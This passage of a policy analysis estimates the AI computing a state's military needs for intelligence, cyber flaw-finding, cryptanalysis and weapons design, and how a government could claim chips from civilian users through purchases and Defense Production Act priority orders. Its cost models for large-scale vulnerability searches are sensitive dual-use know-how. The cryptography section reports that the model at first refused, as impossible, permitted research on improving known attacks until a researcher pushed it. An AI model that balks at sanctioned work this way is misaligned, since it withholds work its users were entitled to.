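These results imply a high k for long cyber jobs. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. A billion tokens over five working days is 200 million per worker-day. If 90% of those tokens come from a cache, 20 million are new. The example state would then have about 2 million worker-equivalents for such work, compared with 5 to 54 million for routine technical tasks.

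### What it costs to find a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what Anthropic spent on some of its searches for software flaws. The company first had the model rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then set a separate copy to work on each file, starting with the most promising. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the cost of finding it is closer to $20,000.

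*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) analysed 200 attempts to find flaws in open-source programs. The attempts used 777 million tokens and 133 succeeded, an average of 5.8 million tokens per success. The agents knew where in each program to start, so an unguided search would probably need more. Spending more did not reliably help. With the same model, one agent program solved all ten of its tasks for under $9, while another solved five for $49. Searching a whole project can take far more tokens. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that one research tool could use over 263 million on a single project.

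A flaw is still a long way from a usable cyber weapon. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate reports that a flaw may exist from confirmed flaws, and confirmed flaws from those an attacker could exploit. Their cost model can be written as:

**cost per exploitable flaw = (searching + checking + proving impact) ÷ (reports × share that are real × share of those that are exploitable)**

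An attack that exploits a real flaw may still be unreliable against a well-defended target. In 2024, a broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a working attack on an iPhone. Buyers at such prices pay for secrecy and reliability as well as for the discovery of the flaw, and cheaper searching provides neither.

### A national search programme

Suppose the example state wants to search 10 billion lines of code, roughly the contents of 5,600 large business applications, in 30 days. Three published costs give a starting point:

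- **A simple scan.** Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* reports that a basic scan of 1.8 million lines cost $315, or about 0.02 cents a line. The company sells competing security tools, so it has a reason to make AI scanners look bad.
- **A contest.** DARPA, the US defence research agency, had seven teams build systems that found and repaired flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems analysed 54 million lines and found 54 of 70 known flaws. The teams spent $82,000 on language models, or 0.15 cents a line, and more than three times as much on other computing.
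- **A thorough scan.** Contrast Security estimated from a partial run that a team of specialised agents would cost $43,000 to $107,000 on its 1.8 million lines, or 2.4 to 5.9 cents a line.

For comparison, the state could copy Anthropic's method on a larger scale. If the average file has 500 lines, there are 20 million files. The state might search the most promising fifth of them, with ten attempts on each file and 50 million tokens per attempt.

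The table converts dollars to tokens at $1 per million, SemiAnalysis' average price. It assumes that 90% of tokens come from a cache and that each chip produces the example's 43 million new tokens a day.

| Search of 10 billion lines | New tokens | H100-equivalents for 30 days | Share of the example state's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scan | 0.18 trillion | 140 | 0.01% |
| At the DARPA contest's cost per line | 1.5 trillion | 1,200 | 0.1% |
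| Thorough scan | 24 to 59 trillion | 19,000 to 46,000 | 2% to 5% |
| Ten long attempts on each promising file | 200 trillion | 155,000 | 16% |

The price per token could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and caching matters even more. Without caching, the long attempts would need 1.6 million chips, more than the state has. The largest difference comes from how intensively the state chooses to search, since the most intensive search uses over a thousand times as many chips as the simplest one on the same code.

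Searching each program once would not be enough. When Contrast Security ran its simple scanner three times on the same program, only 17% of the distinct findings appeared in all three runs. Repeating a search can turn up flaws that earlier runs missed, along with new false alarms. Programmers also keep changing their code, which is a reason to search it again, and each better model is a reason to search everything again.

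The simple scan would run short of people to check its reports long before it ran short of chips. At Contrast Security's rate of findings, 10 billion lines would produce about 20 million reports. If each took half an hour to check, one engineer would need about 4,800 working years to check them all. The thorough scan produces fewer and better reports, but people still have to check them.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, but outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them by late May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. About 91% of those reviewed were real, though the sample was probably not random. The model's severity ratings were less accurate, and only one of eight flaws that it rated critical in published advisories kept that rating after independent scoring.

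The shortage of people probably limits defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only a few flaws that work against the target, while a defender has to fix every serious one. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 it had disclosed. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Attackers have other limits, such as getting access to the target's network, and they lose usable flaws when defenders find and patch them.

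### Discoveries that need few chips

A single discovery can matter more than many routine searches. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks on encryption methods, each of which cost about $100,000 to find. Neither threatened any system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model Mythos Preview found and tested that attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher. The other was on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and took about a week and a billion output tokens.

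At the example's rate, 23 chips generate a billion tokens in a day. Even if the whole AES project used ten times as many tokens, 33 chips could have done it in a week, and the example state could run 30,000 such projects at once. Chips were a smaller obstacle than the model's initial refusal to try to improve on known attacks, which it described as impossible. A researcher had to push it to look for new ideas.

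For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. A state whose computing power doubled every nine months would need almost 20 years to get the same gain from hardware. For discoveries like this, when a capable model appears matters much more than how many chips a state has.

In December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more serious case. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

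*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute. The findings alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, and the government asked the companies to pause this work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and whether to demand a first look at any important results.

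Nobody has said publicly how much compute would be enough, which could mean enough for further research or enough to use the attack. If the research took a thousand times as much compute as the AES project, 10,000 chips could finish it in about 23 days, which the example state could easily manage. Using the attack might require a large calculation for every key. The number of messages an agency could read would then depend on its computing capacity, even though discovering the attack had taken very little compute. Some attacks remain impractical on any hardware. The one on weakened AES requires the attacker to have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which no state could arrange.

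According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. China would then have the idea without having to search for it, so a lead in chips would offer little protection. This may be why the NSA's reported proposals concern people and findings rather than hardware.

Discoveries also need checking, which can take longer than making them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident in it. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

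### Designing weapons

AI agents can propose weapon designs cheaply, but testing those designs is expensive. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work and made little difference where feedback was weak or absent. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. A weapons designer gets feedback from simulations and physical tests, so the number of tokens worth using depends on how quickly those produce results.

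US weapons laboratories probably already have enough chips to generate the proposals. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos shared by scientists from all three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. If it did nothing else, it could produce about 110 billion tokens a day with a model the size of the one in the example, over five times the peak use of Maven in the Iran war. At 10 million tokens per proposal, that is 11,000 proposals a day.

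Simulation needs more computing, and often a different kind. A physics simulation divides an object into many small cells and calculates how quantities such as pressure and temperature change in each cell over time. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied heavily on these simulations to assess their warheads. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, has about 44,500 AMD chips, which count as roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the example state's capacity.

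That comparison is misleading because the H100-equivalent is a poor measure of simulation capacity. Small rounding errors can build up over many steps, so simulations often use 64-bit numbers, while AI models can run on 8-bit or 4-bit ones. An H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents but performs only about 1.3 trillion. The example state's chips would have about 12 times El Capitan's peak 64-bit speed if they were all H100s, but only about a fifth of El Capitan's speed if they were all Blackwell Ultras.

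Software can get around this for some calculations by imitating 64-bit arithmetic on newer chips. Laboratories can also train AI models on past simulations and use them to get approximate answers in a fraction of the time. These models are least reliable for designs unlike the ones they were trained on, which is a serious drawback when searching for new designs.

A hypothetical weapons design programme shows how the chips might be divided. The example assumes that the same chips suit both kinds of work, and real simulations vary enormously in size.

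1. Agents propose 10,000 designs a day, using 10 million new tokens on each. This takes about 2,300 H100-equivalents.
2. A quick simulation of each design occupies one chip for a day, which takes 10,000.
3. The best 100 designs each get a detailed simulation that occupies 1,000 chips for a day, which takes 100,000.

The total is about 112,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of the example state's capacity. Detailed simulation accounts for almost 90% of this total. Doubling the number of agents would add little unless the programme could also simulate more of their ideas.

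Physical testing comes next, and more chips do not make it faster. Engineers have to build a prototype, book a test range, fire the weapon and examine the results. Suppose a missile needs five rounds of two months of design and four months of building and testing, for a total of 30 months. If AI cuts each design stage to a week, the project still takes about 21 months. If better simulations also reduce the number of rounds from five to three, it takes about 13. Computing therefore saves the most time when it makes tests unnecessary. Skipping tests is only safe if the simulations are accurate, and for a new kind of weapon, designers may need the tests to find out whether they are.

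US policy has begun to address experiments as well as computing. The Genesis Mission, launched by President Trump's executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents on one platform. The department must also review robotic laboratories that could carry out experiments under AI direction. These might greatly speed up work on new materials or explosives, where a laboratory can test many small samples in parallel. They would do much less to speed up missile flight tests or tests of how a component ages over several years.

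### The four kinds of work compared

The table compares these estimates with those for intelligence and planning. The high figure for intelligence covers reading every message and viewing every image in the earlier examples. A state doing all four kinds of work at full scale would need roughly 440,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the top of that range is more than the example state has for all civilian and military purposes.

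| Kind of work | Rough H100-equivalents needed | Need for speed | Main limits besides chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Up to 2,000 for language-model use at the Iran war's peak; 300,000 to 840,000 to read and watch everything | Low for archives, high for moving targets | What sensors can detect; people to check results |
| Planning | 12,000 for 10,000 simulated campaigns a day | Moderate, because decisions follow one another | Realism of the simulated enemy; weapons available |
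| Cyber | Under 100 for some discoveries; 19,000 to 155,000 for a monthly search of 10 billion lines | Low for searches, high against an active opponent | Access to targets; people to check and patch flaws |
| Design | 112,000, mostly for simulation | Moderate, because each round depends on the last | Accuracy of simulations; physical tests; factories |

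## Estimating the military's share against civilian demand

Doing all four kinds of military work at full scale would take 440,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but businesses, researchers and the public want the same chips. If the armed forces and intelligence agencies obtain 5% of the example state's 1,000,000 chips, the military share, s, is 0.05 and they have:

- 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 chips
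- 50,000 × 43 million ≈ 2.2 trillion tokens a day
- 2.2 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 0.27 million worker-equivalents, or 2.7 million at 0.8 million tokens per worker-day

These figures assume that military networks can use every chip. The chips could produce enough tokens to cover the peak day of the Iran war more than 100 times over, but they are only 5% to 11% of what full-scale work would need. Whether a government can get 5%, or much more, depends on who would have to give up the chips and how it could make them do so.

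### Who uses the chips now

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the chips that five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
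| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the AI chips then running worldwide. Many of the chips that the five developers did not use belonged to their parent companies, which used them for other purposes. Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that Meta used about half of its own computing to choose which posts and adverts to show.

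This slack may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing, and their computing grows a third faster than the total, which gives them about 80% within five years. If the military claimed chips then, it would take them mostly from the companies that build the leading models.

The military's current share of inference compute is small. Maven's language models needed about 465 chips on the peak day of the Iran war, or 70,000 on the least favourable assumptions. The United States had 2.6 to 5.8 million chips available for inference at the end of 2025, so this one system used between 0.01% and 3% of them. Other military and intelligence uses would add to that, but their volumes are secret.

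### What a military claim displaces

About half of OpenAI's chips, or 870,000, served its roughly one billion users. If the armed forces took 50,000 of these, the company would have 6% less capacity for the same users. It could slow its answers, tighten the limits on free accounts or raise prices.

Rental prices set a minimum on what displaced users lose, because nobody rents a chip that is worth less to them than the rent. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its computing capacity grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the year, an average of roughly 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate, so it paid about $18,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. By May 2026 rental prices had risen by about 30%, which would raise the annual figure to about $23,000.

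A developer that is short of chips may lose much more. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion by the end of March. If half of the chips it had in December served customers, each of those brought in about $50,000 a year. The true figure is probably lower, since Anthropic added chips in those months and cloud companies also run its models on their own chips. The high revenue per chip may explain why Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 a year per chip.

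A government could instead take chips from the developer's own research, which paying customers would not notice at first. This raises both C and s in the equation, because chips once used for research are now used for inference. If the example state moves 50,000 research chips to military work, C becomes 1,050,000 and s is 4.8%, but the armed forces get the same number of chips either way.

The cost of taking research chips is a later next model. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, so a cut would mainly reduce the number of ideas its researchers could test. If a developer's computing normally grows by a factor g each year, the time it needs to get back to where it was is:

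**delay in years = ln(1 ÷ fraction of chips left) ÷ ln(g)**

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer that loses 10% of its research chips recovers in about four weeks, and one that loses half recovers in six months. This assumes that growth continues as before and that progress depends on computing power alone.

A six-month delay might still be worthwhile for routine work, despite the substantial loss it causes. Better algorithms roughly triple the work each chip can do every year, so with models that arrive six months late, each chip does about 1.7 times less work. If the example state has another million chips doing research and moves half of them to the armed forces, the military's 50,000 chips become 550,000, which far outweighs that loss. The extra chips don't make up for the delay when a discovery, such as a new attack on a cipher,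 requires the next model.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

In April 2026, the White House treated civilian customers as competitors for the government's AI capacity. Anthropic had announced its flaw-finding model Mythos early that month but judged it too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including the NSA and operators of critical infrastructure, so they could test their own systems. It then planned to add about 70 more.

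The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration objected partly because of the risk of misuse, which was more pressing after a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement. The administration was also concerned that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra chips would take time to arrive.

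Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, and said it was discussing additional users with the government.

Anthropic probably had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates, which supports the officials on that point. Whether 70 more customers would have strained its supply depends on how they used the model. Suppose each had 100 million lines of code and searched all of it in a month. By the earlier estimates for searching code, a thorough scan would take 190 to 460 chips per organisation, and ten long attempts on each promising file would take 1,550. For 70 organisations, that is 13,000 to 109,000 chips, or 1% to 9% of Anthropic's December total.

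Those estimates assume a model with 200 billion active parameters. If Mythos needs five times as much computing per token, the range becomes 6% to 46%. Anthropic's reply is plausible if customers scanned their code gradually, but if they all ran intensive searches at once, so is the White House's worry. The company could also have addressed that worry by reserving capacity for the government and making other customers wait.

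The shortage, if there was one, eased quickly. By 20 May Anthropic had agreed to rent Colossus 1, which added about a quarter to the compute it had in December. In June, unclear guidance rather than a lack of chips was holding back government use. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at federal agencies said they had no clear direction on how to get the model and use it on their networks.

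On 12 June the administration went further and ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to a newer version, Mythos 5, on national security grounds, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Two weeks later it partly reversed the order, allowing more than 100 companies and institutions to use the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). That number is close to the 120 that the White House had resisted in April. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day.

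The episode matters for estimating s because the government tried to protect its access by limiting other customers, without buying or requisitioning any chips. Such pressure is cheap and fast, but it works only on companies that need the government's goodwill, and it leaves no record that an analyst could use to calculate a share.

### Buying capacity

The simplest way for a state to raise s is to pay for more compute. Renting 50,000 H100-equivalents for a year costs about $1.2 billion at $23,000 per chip, or $2.5 billion at the highest price implied by the Colossus deal. The US Navy fired about $3.1 billion worth of Tomahawk missiles in the first four weeks of the Iran war, so a rich state can afford a 5% share even in peacetime. Hardware for secret work costs more, but probably not enough to change that conclusion.

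Getting the capacity quickly is harder than paying for it. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes that buyers of large-scale computing must often sign long-term contracts with hyperscalers. Other customers have already contracted for much of the capacity, so a late buyer has to wait for new data centres or persuade an existing customer to give up its share. The plan recommends developing spot and forward markets for computing, like those for commodities. With a forward market, a defence ministry could buy the right to capacity at a future date and resell it if no crisis came.

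Budget rules also cause delays. The stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 bars agencies from starting any project that had no funding in the previous fiscal year (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). A Pentagon office that decided in October to rent 50,000 chips under a new programme would have had to wait until at least December. Offices can also buy too little compute, as the Army did when its shared pool of tokens ran out in June.

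An agreement made in advance could avoid most of these delays. The Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed the Pentagon to prioritize agreements with cloud providers and other operators that would "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). More than 16 months later, there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has signed one. It may have done so secretly, or put a similar clause in an ordinary cloud contract.

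In a crisis, an agreement that guaranteed the Pentagon 50,000 chips within a day would be far more useful than one that gave it first claim on whatever chips became free. The Action Plan leaves the amount, the notice period and the compensation for displaced customers to the negotiators.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

If no agreement exists, the US government can still require companies to serve it first. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, allows this under its first part, Title I. A priority order for computing would work like this:

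1. The Pentagon places an order with a cloud company, marks it with a priority rating and sets a delivery date.
2. The company must accept the order if it normally sells that kind of service, and must put it ahead of unrated orders if it could not otherwise deliver on time.
3. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers if it needs more chips or equipment to fill the order.
4. Other customers wait. The Act protects the company from claims for damages when obeying the order makes it break their contracts.

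The government still pays for what it orders. It cannot use the Act to seize a data centre, because Congress let the original power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Other states, including China, may have more direct means.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) confirms that Title I of the Defense Production Act covers services as well as materials, so an order for cloud computing appears to fall within it. The lawyer Joel Dodge made a related case for chips in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (2024). He points out that the government already counts information technology, including cloud computing, among its critical infrastructure sectors, and that Congress added the protection of critical infrastructure to the Act's definition of national defence in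 2003. Dodge was arguing for a publicly owned cloud, and nobody has tested the argument with a large military claim on AI chips.

Both sources say the president must make two findings before using Title I. The material must be scarce and essential to national defence, and there must be no other way to meet the defence need without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute requires these findings for control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order for 1% of the country's capacity might therefore not need them, while an order for half almost certainly would.

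A priority order can secure chips without securing the model the armed forces want to run on them. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses of Claude. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the Act's role in it. The Pentagon later barred the company as a supply-chain risk, which left the armed forces with fewer models to choose from.

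A government could also issue a priority order to a chip manufacturer. At the end of 2025 the industry was selling about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, or roughly 50,000 a day, so the example's 5% share equals about one day of global sales. The chips would take three to six months to install, which makes this option more useful to a government that expects a war next year than to one already fighting.

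Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president buy goods and subsidise their production. Its standing fund can hold up to $750 million, not counting money appropriated in the current year. At about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of a data centre, that would buy about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A bill before the House would raise the cap to $2 billion, enough for about 61,000. Purchases above $50 million need Congress's approval, but presidents often waive this requirement. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for programmes under the Act in the 2027 fiscal year, and the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions.

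Recent uses of the Act show the same priorities. The administration used it in June to rebuild weapons stocks after the Iran war, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that two orders in April covered grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. More electricity would let everyone run more chips, which would raise C without changing s.

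The Act also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies can coordinate without breaking competition law. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, wants to use these agreements for supply-chain problems and said they would let companies "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Cloud companies could use one to plan how to divide a sudden military demand among themselves, so that no single company lost a tenth of its customers' capacity while its rivals lost none.

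All these powers are temporary. They were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended them to 11 December. They were still in use on 22 October, when Trump invoked the Act for oil production, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Congress has let the Act lapse before, in late 2025 and from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

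The House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. If it became law, the Pentagon could no longer use priority orders to build up its share of compute quietly in peacetime. The restriction would matter less in a crisis, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

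### The defence of xAI's power supply

On 15 June 2026 the US Justice Department argued in court that the entire data centre of a private company, xAI, was a military necessity. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI for running dozens of gas turbines without permits, in breach of the Clean Air Act. xAI replied that the turbines were temporary and mobile and did not need the permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit threatened national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations (eWeek, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

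The department's evidence was a statement by the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley. According to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), he said that a government version of xAI's Grok model ran in Maven, and that Maven's users processed nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. He also credited the system with helping US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. He did not explain what Grok contributed to the campaign, which also relied on Claude.

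At the example's rate, 2 billion tokens a day takes about 47 chips. The unfavourable assumptions used for Maven's wartime peak multiply that by 150, to about 7,000 chips, which is still only about 1% of the 615,000 that xAI had at the end of 2025. The armed forces' own use could therefore justify keeping only a small part of the site running.

Stanley also said that losing the power plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train future versions of Grok, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to keep pace with adversaries. By this reasoning, the military has a stake in all of a supplier's research chips, including those that never run military workloads. But xAI had already agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a company the Pentagon had barred, which weakens the argument because it suggests xAI did not need all its chips for Grok.

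If a smaller training budget at xAI would harm national security, so would a priority order that moved its research chips to military inference. A government that accepts Stanley's argument should therefore take capacity from paying customers before taking it from research.

### How much a government can take

The cost to civilian users rises faster than the number of chips taken, because the first chips to go are those that users value least. Suppose that the example state's users would spend $23 billion a year on chips however few were left, so that halving the supply would double the price. Adding up the value of each chip as it is taken away gives:

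**yearly cost to users = $23 billion × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s))**

| Military share | Chips | Worker-equivalents | Yearly cost to civilian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 54,000 to 540,000 | $0.2 billion |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.27 to 2.7 million | $1.2 billion |
| 20% | 200,000 | 1.1 to 11 million | $5 billion |
| 50% | 500,000 | 2.7 to 27 million | $16 billion |
| 90% | 900,000 | 4.8 to 48 million | $53 billion |

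The assumption about spending is a guess, and the formula probably understates the cost when the military's share is high, because a hospital or bank that has rebuilt its work around AI can't quickly go back to working without it.

In peacetime, lost investment may limit a government sooner than these costs do. Cloud companies borrow and build because customers sign long contracts, and customers will sign fewer if the government might take the capacity at any time. Suppose that frequent priority orders cut the growth of the example state's stock from 2.5-fold to twofold a year. After three years it would have 8 million chips instead of 15.6 million. The armed forces would gain almost nothing by doubling their share, since 10% of the smaller stock is 800,000 chips and 5% of the larger one is 780,000. Buying at market prices, under contracts signed well ahead, avoids most of this damage.

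A state can take a much larger share in a short war. Taking half of the example state's inference chips for 38 days, the length US forces reported for their strikes on Iran, would cost users about $1.7 billion. That is slightly more than the cost of a 5% share for a full year, but it provides ten times as many chips during the fighting. Users can also postpone some of their work for a few weeks, but not for a year.

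In a long war, defence's share of GDP offers a rough guide. The United States now spends about 3% of its GDP on defence, and it spent nearly 40% at the height of the Second World War. A government fighting for survival could also halt training. If the example state has 2 million chips and half of them do research, stopping that research doubles C to 2 million. A 40% share is then 800,000 chips, or 4.3 to 43 million worker-equivalents. That is 16 times what the 5% share provides, and it falls within the range needed to do all four kinds of military work at full scale.

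Going much beyond that could weaken the war effort. Arms manufacturers use AI to design parts and write software, and power companies and banks use it to defend their networks. The organisations with access to Mythos in April were using it to look for flaws in their own systems. If a government moved the chips running this work to the NSA, the agency could search more of the enemy's software, but flaws at home would go unfixed for longer.

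## Counting the capacity that works on military networks

An armed force can rent 50,000 chips, or obtain them with priority orders, and still be unable to use them for secret work. The usable fraction, u, accounts for this. Because u can differ greatly between kinds of work, a single figure for a whole armed force can mislead.

### What a data centre needs before it can hold secrets

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". IL5 is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). IL6 covers data classified up to secret, and IL7 covers highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Staff reach classified data over separate networks, SIPR for secret data and JWICS for top secret data.

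Renting an ordinary data centre does not connect it to these networks. Its machines share cables, storage and management software with other customers' machines, and most can reach the internet. Amazon keeps its government regions physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Its first top-secret region, launched in 2014, was air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks.

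The building and its staff must also meet security requirements. US agencies handle the most sensitive intelligence in sealed, accredited rooms or buildings called SCIFs. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) notes that the rules for government cloud facilities also cover employees' nationality. Staff who run classified machines need security clearances, so a cloud company can't simply send its usual technicians.

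Officials must then authorise each system to operate and to connect to the network. DefenseScoop reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, counted these authorisations among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" he was trying to clear. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok became available there nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026, and only at IL5. Contract negotiations may explain part of the delay.

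Replacing an approved model is also slow. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 and had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven had switched months earlier, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. In late October, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the replacements were adequate (*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

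Each year, better algorithms roughly triple the work a chip can do. A military whose approved models are nine months behind the newest public ones therefore gets about 3^0.75 ≈ 2.3 times less work from each chip. That loss belongs in e ÷ k because the chips still run. But if a job needs the newer model, u is zero for that job until officials approve the model.

### Estimating u

Multiplying three fractions gives a usable estimate:

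**u = fraction of the military's chips on the right network × fraction of those running a suitable approved model × fraction of the time that sites and links work**

Suppose the example state's armed forces have 5% of its 1,000,000 chips, or 50,000. Of these, 20,000 are in ordinary commercial data centres and the other 30,000 are on military networks. Suppose also that 75% of the chips on each military network run a suitable model and that sites and links work 90% of the time. These figures are invented because governments do not publish the real ones.

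| Military network | Chips | Usable chips | u | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive unclassified | 15,000 | 10,125 | 0.20 | 54,000 to 540,000 |
| Secret | 12,000 | 8,100 | 0.16 | 44,000 to 440,000 |
| Top secret | 3,000 | 2,025 | 0.04 | 11,000 to 110,000 |

Adding the rows gives an overall u of about 0.4, but an agency that wanted to read intercepted messages and follow up the suspicious ones would probably do so at top secret. The earlier estimate for that job was 256,000 chips, and this state has 2,025 usable top-secret chips, less than 1% of what the job needs.

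Emergency powers raise s, the military's share of chips, much faster than they raise u, the fraction of those chips that a given network can use. If the government used priority orders to increase the military share to 20%, the armed forces would have 200,000 chips, but the 150,000 new ones would be in ordinary data centres. The top-secret network would still have 2,025 usable chips, so its output would not change and its u would fall from 0.04 to 0.01.

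Chips in ordinary data centres can still do useful work, such as searching open-source code for flaws, examining commercial satellite images or running simulations that contain no secret data. Staff can then copy the results to a classified network, which is easier than moving secrets the other way. But a request can itself reveal sensitive information. If an agency asks a commercial system to search the software of one country's air-defence radars, anyone who can see the request learns that the agency is interested in them.

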